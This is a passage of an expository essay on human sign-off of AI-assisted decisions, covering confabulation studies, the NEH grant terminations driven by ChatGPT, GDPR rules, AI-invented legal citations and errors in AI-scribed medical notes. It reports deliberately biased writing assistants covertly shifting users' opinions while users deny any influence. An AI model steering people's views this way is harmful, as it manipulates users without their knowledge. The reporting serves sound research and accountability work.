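People sometimes admit to relying on the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), when participants reported using no evidence, they said they had relied on the AI's explanation 59 percent of the time and on their own knowledge 27 percent of the time. In these cases they agreed with the AI's advice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when they reported using some evidence. Participants chose whether to use the evidence, so using it may not be what made them disagree more often.

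### People misstate their reasons without AI too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out their own reasons as an onlooker would, by thinking of something that could plausibly have caused the choice. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation.

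Identical stockings are an unusual case because there is no good reason to choose one over another. Loan applicants differ in real ways. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people often get their reasons right when the true cause is obvious and plausible. High debts are a plausible cause of a refusal, so an officer who names them will often be right. But Neil also named them because they were plausible.

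Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) went further and got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. One said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

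*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI answers is swapped. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. One had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The swapped answer wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

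Some of the justifications matched the participant's original choice, so people may have remembered more than they reported. The task was also paid online work about unfamiliar text. Wu notes that when researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. A loan officer would surely notice if a file said "approved" after a long argument with the applicant, but might not notice on the fortieth file of the day.

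The records people left before AI already contained some invented reasons. AI makes these records worse only if it influences people in ways they don't report or makes reasons easier to invent.

### Does AI change people's reasons without their noticing?

The best-studied case is writing with an assistant that suggests the next words. In an experiment described in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant's suggestions leaned toward one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph that took that side as people who wrote without AI.

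*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the assistant moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of its words.

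In the other experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions, then, weeks later, had them write about subjects such as the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the AI's position. Telling people about the bias didn't help, whether before or after they wrote. Most denied that the assistant had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports.

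An assistant can also change a person's reason without changing their opinion, which matters most for a written record. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. They found that participants stopped asking themselves what they thought and started asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant, who shared the assistant's negative view of social media, said "I probably would've given a different reason". Another denied any influence because they had rejected some suggestions. In 1,291 logged sessions, people also tended to write about the subjects the AI brought up.

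A loan officer could easily do the same. Suppose an officer feels uneasy about an application because the applicant's business looks shaky, and the tool suggests the applicant's debts as the reason. The officer agrees that the debts are high and writes that down. The file is then accurate but omits the officer's concern about the business.

Loi describes how this can happen to honest scholars. An author who explored an argument with an AI and later rewrote every sentence tends to remember the rewriting and to think of the AI's part as scaffolding. People may also like the AI's version better. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote an opinion paragraph and then edited an AI-written one. They preferred the AI's in 63 percent of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own had.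 Perhaps it did, since many people struggle to put their views into words, but somebody who had just adopted a new view would say the same.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources people said had helped them with the sources that had changed their ratings. The researchers showed 278 people a product description, then an AI summary and customer reviews in varying order, and asked for a rating at each stage. Afterwards, people ranked the sources by helpfulness. For buying intentions, the ranking matched the measured influence in 67 percent of cases. In 28 percent, people ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had influenced them more, and the reverse happened in only 5 percent. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and a source can be helpful without changing a rating. Still, the imbalance suggests that people tend to overlook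 the AI's influence.

If people follow AI advice because of the reasons given with it, they should follow it less when those reasons are removed. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this on 1,269 people, using the dilemma of whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

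| ChatGPT's advice | Thought pushing was right, with an argument | Thought pushing was right, without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger | 70 percent | 77 percent |
| Don't push | 27 percent | 23 percent |

The advice had a large effect, and the argument made no significant difference to it. But among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who saw an argument rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.49 for those who didn't. The argument seems to have made people more comfortable with the decision without making them more likely to reach it. Krügel and colleagues think people wanted a way out of the dilemma and justified their answer afterwards, as Neil did.

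That result comes from a single dilemma and from answers ChatGPT gave in 2022. A later study with small groups, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), found instead that AI answers changed people's moral judgments much more when they came with reasons. The question is still open, and the answer probably depends on whether people can judge the reasons they get.

AI advice also doesn't always change decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a decision with a chatbot or another person before making it, with real incentives, and neither kind of advice changed what they did. The writing experiments used assistants that researchers had biased on purpose, so half a point is not an estimate of an ordinary assistant's effect. Their participants were also members of the public giving opinions. An experienced officer with a file and a guideline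 should be harder to sway, though *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people can doubt parts of an AI's argument and still move towards its conclusion, especially if they know little about the subject.

### Reports of causes, or public commitments?

How much this matters depends on the purpose of giving reasons. On one view, a stated reason is a report of what caused the decision, so a confabulated reason is worse than none. For example, if a bank wants fewer bad refusals and believes the reason in Neil's file, it might revise its debt guideline, which would not address his queue.

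The other view treats a reason as a public commitment. Frederick Schauer's *Giving Reasons* (1995) points out that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If the bank refused this applicant because her payments would reach 50 percent, it should also refuse the next applicant at 50 percent, unless it can point to a relevant difference. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people use reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and that by giving a reason they tell others what to expect from them in future.

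On this view, Neil's reason is worth having even though he found it after the decision. When the applicant proves that the true figure is 36 percent, Neil has to approve the loan or give another reason that she can dispute. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, takes a similar view of AI-written scholarship. Jing asks whether somebody can state the reasons, answer objections, and revise or withdraw the conclusion, leaving aside what went on in anyone's mind.

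The two views suit different readers of the file. The applicant wants a reason the bank has to stand by, while an auditor trying to prevent the next mistake wants to know what happened.

Commitments bind people only if somebody compares their decisions. A typical loan file contains several possible reasons to refuse, so Neil could cite debts on Monday and a short job history on Tuesday, then approve similar applicants on Wednesday because the tool recommended it. An auditor could catch this by listing everyone whose payments exceeded 50 percent and counting how many he approved. If he approved 40 percent of them without noting a relevant difference, he isn't keeping to the reason he gave, and it probably wasn't his actual reason for refusing either.

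The reason also has to be specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones, while those who also had to write a reason accepted 41 percent and were no less likely to accept the good ones. So asking people for reasons when they decide can improve their decisions. But many of the reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions were phrases such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", which would fit almost any suggestion.

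### Applying the reason to the next case

A person can keep a commitment only if they can tell what it requires. Jill could tell what hers required where the debts were concerned, although she never assessed them, because anyone can divide payments by income.

Suppose the tool's explanation is instead "spending pattern indicates unstable income". Jill can copy that into the form just as easily. The next applicant is a ski instructor who earns nothing in summer and the same amount every winter. Jill can't say whether that counts as unstable, so she asks the tool. If the supplier then updates the tool and it treats ski instructors differently, the bank's commitment has changed without anyone at the bank deciding to change it.

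The bank can still owe the applicant a correction or compensation, since organizations are often bound by things that no single employee understands. If a colleague in the credit department knows what "unstable income" means and how to recognize it, Jill can ask that colleague, who can apply the reason. If nobody there knows, only the tool can apply it, and the bank has to trust that the explanation matches how the tool works, which is a separate problem.

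A quick way to test whether a signer can use a reason is to change the facts and ask again, for example by asking how much the applicant would have needed to earn for the loan to fit the guideline. Ruth, Omar and Jill could all work out that $2,500 is 45 percent of about $5,560. To answer the same kind of question about the ski instructor, Jill would have to go back to the tool. Neil would also get the calculation right, which shows that he understands the reason he gave, but not that it played any part in the refusal.

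## What do courts and regulators require of the person who signs?

In June 1933 Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Agriculture, signed an order cutting the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a full hearing first. Officials had gathered more than 10,000 pages of evidence before Wallace took office. He later testified that he had dipped into the record from time to time, taken the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed the proposed findings with his staff.

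The agents sued, alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read the evidence, and the dispute reached the US Supreme Court four times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary could let an examiner take the evidence and let staff sift it, but he had to consider and appraise it himself. The Secretary's own statement that he had followed the proper procedure was not conclusive proof that he had.

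In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the US Supreme Court voided Secretary Wallace's order because the officials who argued the government's side had also drafted the findings, and the agents never had a fair chance to answer those findings. The justices did not base their decision on how much Wallace had read, and they added that courts shouldn't probe the Secretary's mental processes if he gave the required hearing. Wallace had described the order as his "own independent reactions" to his staff's findings, and an official who had read only an AI system's summary could describe an order in much the same way.

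Wallace then issued a new order covering the same period, and the agents' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record. In the fourth Morgan decision (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this questioning should never have happened. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how they reached a decision, and Frankfurter thought officials deserved the same respect.

An official has to consider the evidence, but people who challenge the decision usually can't ask whether the official did. One decent reason is that officials who had to defend every signature in person would have little time for anything else. Another is that they might misremember why they decided. Courts normally presume that officials did their job, and judge the decision by the written reasons and the documents behind it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed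 questioning where an official had made no formal findings, or where challengers could make a strong showing of bad faith. A well-written order therefore protects its signer from most questions, and AI has made such orders easy to produce.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for scholarship, archives and museums. In April 2025 more than 1,400 people and organizations received notices ending their NEH grants, which were worth over $100 million in total. The notices carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman.

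Several scholarly associations, a writers' group and seven grant recipients sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. In May 2026, Judge McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them and described in detail how the government had picked the grants.

President Trump had ordered agencies to end programmes related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff first rated the grants awarded since January 2021 by how closely they related to DEI and a few other subjects. Then Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House's cost-cutting office. Neither had experience of government, administering grants or judging humanities projects.

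Fox wanted to find more grants to end, including among those that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and answer in under 120 characters. He testified that he hadn't defined DEI for ChatGPT and wasn't sure how it understood the term. When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether they had looked at the grant applications or any outside sources, he answered, "We did not."

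ChatGPT classified a project restoring the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany as related to DEI, on the grounds that the project celebrated the architecture and culture of the period. It classified an edition of the laws of classical Rome and old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra the same way. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, its answer was a summary of the project followed by "#DEI". Fox copied these answers into the "DEI Rationale" column of the lists of grants to end.

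McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he noticed that some made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that a grant should continue if its rationale showed no connection to DEI, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE staff drafted the notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

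A grant recipient who read the notice would have got most of this wrong.

| Question | What the notice showed | What the lawsuit uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | McDonald | Fox and Cavanaugh |
| Who signed? | McDonald | DOGE staff, who had his permission to use his name |
| Why did the grant end? | New priorities, and failure to comply with the grant's terms | A supposed link to DEI, or an award made under President Biden |
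| What did they check? | Nothing mentioned | Short descriptions, for most grants with a one-line rationale |

The claim about compliance was baseless, because McMahon found that DOGE had never examined whether any recipient had broken the terms. The notice had everything an action record needs, including a named official, a date and a stated reason, but only the date and the fact that the grant had ended were reliable.

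### What did the court decide?

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants, because Congress had given that responsibility to the agency's chairman, and McDonald's signature was "simply a fig leaf". Ending grants for their supposed viewpoint, or for their association with the previous administration, violated the First Amendment. Choosing which grants to end by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

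The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's chosen instrument and that she could not distinguish between them. She wrote that lawyers who file invented citations could equally say "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT." DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense, and the government couldn't name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

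The court didn't decide whether officials must review AI output before acting on it. The question would have come up most directly in the claim that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", which is unlawful under the Administrative Procedure Act. To decide such a claim, a court asks whether the agency examined the relevant facts and gave a satisfactory explanation. In 2025 McMahon thought the claim likely to succeed, but only to the extent that it rested on the First Amendment violation. In 2026 she didn't rule on it, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs had already won everything the claim could have got them.

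The lack of review mattered mainly because it defeated the government's excuse. If Fox had read every application and agreed with every rationale, the terminations would still have been unlawful. He did agree with some of the rationales. When a lawyer asked why a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black citizens of Louisiana in 1873, counted as DEI, he replied that it was "focused on a singular race". He may have had that reason at the time or come up with it when questioned, but it was unconstitutional either way.

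*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) concludes that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. This is good advice, but it goes further than the ruling. Ascher also treats ChatGPT's answers as the basis for ending all 1,400 grants, but the court counted 1,057 that ended because of a supposed link to DEI. The final lists also drew on ratings by NEH staff.

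A federal appeals court is considering the equal protection question in the case, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

### What it took to find out

When the court first asked for the documents behind the decision, the government produced 27. None explained how the grants were chosen, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ordered a fuller search, and the government produced about 3,700 more. The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath, the kind of questioning Frankfurter had discouraged.

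She relied partly on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason was contrived. The Court said that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". A court that suspects a stated reason is false can therefore examine what the real reason was, but someone must first give it grounds for suspicion.

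The plaintiffs here included national associations with thousands of members, and it still took them a year. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the playwright Larry Kramer, had $10,000 left to collect when his grant ended. If he had sued alone, he would probably have spent more than that on lawyers before seeing any spreadsheets.

Some evidence was gone by then because the officials had used Signal, a messaging app, and set their messages to delete automatically. McMahon criticized this but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and hadn't shown that anyone meant to keep evidence from them.

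The surviving record was unusually revealing because a spreadsheet contained both the question and the answers. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans and no for one for veterans in West Texas, with the explanation that the second "focuses on veterans". If Fox had sorted the grants in his head, the plaintiffs would have had much more trouble proving how he did it. But once they had the full record, it contained no better reasons than these, and for many of the grants the 120 characters from ChatGPT were the only written explanation.

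### When does human involvement count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the company must then usually let them put their case to a human and contest the result. A company can avoid these requirements by having an employee make the decision, which gives it a reason to add an employee who only approves the system's output without reviewing it.

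Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators finalized in 2018, a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam applied a similar standard to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The judges held that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, partly because it hadn't explained their qualifications.

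The EU Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. But the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU judges held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. Article 22 therefore still applies when a loan officer, like Jill, always follows the tool. It is still unclear how often an officer would have to depart from the score for Article 22 not to apply.

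In February 2025 the same court ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

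The right to this explanation depends on the decision being automated, so a bank that adds a careful human reviewer may owe the applicant less information about the score than a bank without one. Other EU laws, including those on consumer credit, partly fill this gap.

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling (automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it. The Act also lets organizations automate many more decisions, provided they tell people, hear their objections and offer human review. Strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

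An inspector can apply these tests without knowing what the reviewer was thinking. Documents and interviews can show whether the reviewer had the power to say no, knew the subject, saw more than the tool's output and had time to look at it. The GDPR didn't apply to the NEH case, but the case would have failed nearly every test. McDonald knew the humanities and had the legal authority, but DOGE overruled him. Fox had the real power but no relevant experience, and he hadn't seen the applications.

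The rate of disagreement is another useful sign. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 1 in 100 is wrong, and catches half of the wrong ones. They should disagree about five times, and the chance of no disagreements is under 1 percent. A reviewer who never disagrees is either using an extremely good tool or not really reviewing. The rate is only useful if the organization records disagreements and managers don't respond by setting a quota for them.

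### Lawyers, judges and invented cases

US lawyers work under a more personal duty. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion or similar paper filed in a civil case, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. By filing it, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal arguments have a basis in law and that the factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer can't leave this to a trusted subordinate, because the signature means that the lawyer "personally has applied his own judgment". Wallace's staff could sift the evidence for him, but a lawyer who signs a brief has to stand behind the inquiry personally. (Since 1993 the lawyer's firm normally shares any penalty.)

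In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known AI case, a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz relied on ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca trusted Schwartz's research and didn't read the cases cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they kept defending the cases after the other side couldn't find them.

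Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court rulings worldwide that deal with AI-invented material, mostly false citations. By November 2025 it held more than 500 rulings and was growing daily. Many involve people representing themselves, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, so the number of filings that contain them must be higher.

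Courts catch invented cases because they are easy to check. An opponent who searches a legal database for the case will find nothing, which is strong evidence that the signer never looked it up. A judge would have more trouble telling whether a brief that misunderstands real cases came from a lawyer who trusted a chatbot or from one who read carefully and got it wrong. Rule 11 therefore works best against the most obvious failures to read.

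A trial judge in a Georgia divorce case made the same mistake, issuing an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. An appeals court threw it out in June 2025, fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it suspected that AI had produced the cases.

A month later, two federal judges withdrew their own orders. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion with made-up quotations, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order naming people who weren't parties to the case. Wingate at first blamed clerical errors and took the original order off the public docket. In October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to them, both judges explained that staff had used AI. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, a clerk in Wingate's had used the AI search tool Perplexity, and both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate told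 Grassley that a second clerk would now review every draft and that staff would attach printouts of the cited cases before it reached him.

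## What happens to the medical record when AI drafts it and a clinician signs?

A family doctor may sign twenty clinical notes in a day. Many of those notes now begin with an ambient AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the note for the clinician to check and sign. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) reports that about 30 percent of physician practices use one. At Kaiser Permanente, more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million visits in 14 months. Health care organizations spent about $600 million on these tools in 2025, according to *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* in Becker's Hospital Review.

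People who read the note later take it as the clinician's own account. The next doctor may stop or continue a drug based on it. An insurer may refuse to pay for spinal surgery unless the history includes a certain number of weeks of physical therapy, as a neurosurgeon told Guo, Hu and colleagues for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). US federal courts accept medical records as evidence despite the usual ban on hearsay. They also make an exception for what patients tell doctors to get treatment, because patients have good reason to tell the truth.

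Brian Lichtenstein, a hospital doctor at Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, stated the traditional rule in an article by the scribe company Abridge (2025): "If you didn't write it down, it didn't happen." AI scribes create the opposite problem, because a signed note can now describe something that never happened and that no person wrote down.

### From the microphone to the signature

A scribe works in stages, and each stage has only the output of the one before, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. Suppose Paul, who is 58, comes to the clinic with his wife about a sore knee, and Dr. Cole switches on the scribe. (The visit is fictional, but clinicians and researchers have reported errors of each kind.)

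The microphone picks up only sound. Paul points to his left knee and says "it hurts here". Dr. Cole feels some swelling and wonders about gout, but mentions neither. The draft will probably leave out which knee hurts, the swelling and the possible gout. Dr. Cole could add them from memory, but nothing in the draft will remind her that they're missing. Some of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed now describe what they see out loud, for example telling a patient there's a rash on their right arm.

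Next, speech-recognition software converts the sound into the words it calculates are most likely. Some of its mistakes are obvious. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe how the scribe at their Amsterdam hospital turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. A wrong number is harder to notice because the sentence still makes sense. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of narrated orthodontic records in which one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Recognition software also tends to drop or mishear short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", and it makes more errors with Black patients than with white patients.

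The software then has to work out who said what. Dr. Cole asks, "Chest pain when you climb stairs?" and Paul answers "uh-uh". If the software misses his answer and attributes the question to him, the draft will read "Patient reports chest pain when climbing stairs." That sentence would look normal in a note about a 58-year-old man, so Dr. Cole can catch the error only if she remembers what Paul said. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues about a draft that recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's own. Another draft included a conversation about someone else's chemotherapy, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss.

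A language model writes the draft from the transcript. Dr. Cole told Paul he might have arthritis, but the draft may list arthritis as a diagnosis. The model can also keep a statement the patient later corrected, or add an examination that never took place. Dr. Cole has a better chance of spotting these errors, since she knows what she concluded and what she examined. The drafting stage also removes some errors. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five products in which 19.5 percent of the errors in the transcripts reached the notes.

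Finally, Dr. Cole reads the draft, corrects the errors she notices and signs. Her signature covers every sentence, including the one about chest pain. The hospital or the scribe company may delete the audio within weeks.

### What 31 physicians found in their drafts

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, volunteered to test an AI scribe. They used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked them to look for four kinds of error and score each one from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected).

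| Error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0 percent) | 7 |
| Hallucination, meaning information nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5 percent) | 9 |
| Inclusion of something from the visit that was wrong or credited to the wrong person | 33 (9.3 percent) | 5 |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1 percent) | 2 |

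Some drafts had more than one error. About 68 percent had no problem worth scoring, while 19 drafts (5.3 percent) had at least one that scored 4 or 5. One of these wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. Omissions were more common than hallucinations but half as likely to be serious. If 5.3 percent held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts contained a serious error before the physicians edited them.

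The true rate could well be higher, because the physicians checked the drafts against their own memories. If Dr. Cole had forgotten Paul's "uh-uh", she would have rated the sentence about chest pain as correct. Researchers who know exactly what people said tend to find more errors. Kuhn cites a test of two products on simulated visits in which 70 percent of 44 drafts had at least one error, with an average of 2.9 per draft. In the test of five products, 26.3 percent of key clinical details were missing or wrong, and about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. These tests used different products and definitions, so the physicians' memories may explain only part of the gap.

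What later doctors read about Paul could also depend partly on which AI scribe his clinic uses. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, gave six AI scribes recordings of four standardized visits. All six wrote good or excellent notes, but none was consistently free of errors. O'Kane and colleagues report that when different scribes processed the same visit, only 35.8 percent of their statements were consistent.

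The randomized evidence is mostly about time and workload. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, relies on two randomized trials for its best evidence on scribes. One of them, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5 percent less time on notes than the control group, but those with DAX Copilot saved no significant time. Both groups used their scribe in only about three out of ten visits.

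The researchers used a survey to assess accuracy. Physicians in both groups reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. These results are somewhat reassuring about harm over two months, but they don't show how many errors the physicians signed without noticing.

### How much do clinicians change before signing?

At Davis, the scribe's supplier could provide editing figures for only 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of the notes unchanged. Editing varied widely between physicians. One changed 1.9 percent of the words on average and another 69.3 percent. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) surveyed clinicians in Hawaii about 494 notes. The clinicians reported that 21.1 percent had needed no edits and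 83.6 percent had needed changes to less than a quarter of the text.

A clinician may read a draft carefully and leave it unedited. Of the rated drafts at Davis, 68 percent were free of problems but clinicians left only 14.9 percent unedited, which suggests that they often changed drafts that had nothing seriously wrong with them. One doctor might rewrite half a note because it is long-winded and still miss a wrong dose, while another might read every word and change only the wrong dose. The share of words changed in a single note therefore doesn't show how carefully the doctor read it, though a doctor who suddenly stops changing anything would be worth asking about.

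*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Irvine, compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes that clinicians had edited. Of 713 edits, 40 percent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medications and 26 percent diagnoses (an edit could involve several of these). About 4 percent changed how certain a statement was, but those edits could matter a great deal. For example, one clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug eruption after a negative blood test.

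These edits are good evidence that clinicians often read the drafts closely. But the researchers chose only edited notes and had no audio to check them against, so they couldn't count the mistakes clinicians missed or tell whether every change was correct.

### Are notes written without AI any better?

Clinicians left things out of medical records before AI began drafting them. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of home nursing in which nurses left out of their records about half of the patient problems and a fifth of the interventions they had discussed aloud. Some of those omissions were reasonable, because the problem was minor or outside the nurse's job.

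Doctors also record things that didn't happen. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), Carl Berdahl and colleagues had observers follow nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits. The observers could confirm only 53 percent of the physical examinations the doctors documented. Many of the doctors used templates that filled in normal findings.

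Clinicians also copy notes forward, pasting an old note into a new one and changing what needs changing. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 100 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that half of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Copying saves time and can preserve useful history, but it also preserves errors. A diagnosis that one doctor only suspected can look well established after ten colleagues have pasted it into their notes.

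An AI scribe that drafts from a new conversation copies less old text, but its own errors can be copied into later notes. If Dr. Cole signs the sentence about chest pain, a cardiologist may copy it into a referral, and a third doctor may then treat the two notes as independent evidence.

The fairest direct comparison so far favours humans. Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers. UW Medicine reports that 30 people scored the notes without knowing who had written them, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the doctor and patient wore masks. But the human note-takers had an unusually easy job, because they worked from recordings and had no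 patients waiting.

An unedited AI draft is probably less accurate than a note written by a person who is concentrating on it. O'Kane and colleagues conclude that AI drafts omit less than the notes doctors write in practice but add more irrelevant or invented detail. The most important comparison would be between signed AI-drafted notes and signed ordinary notes, with both checked against recordings of the visits. Until someone does that on a large scale, nobody can say with much confidence whether AI scribes have made the medical record more or less accurate.

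### Why a fuller note can be a weaker record

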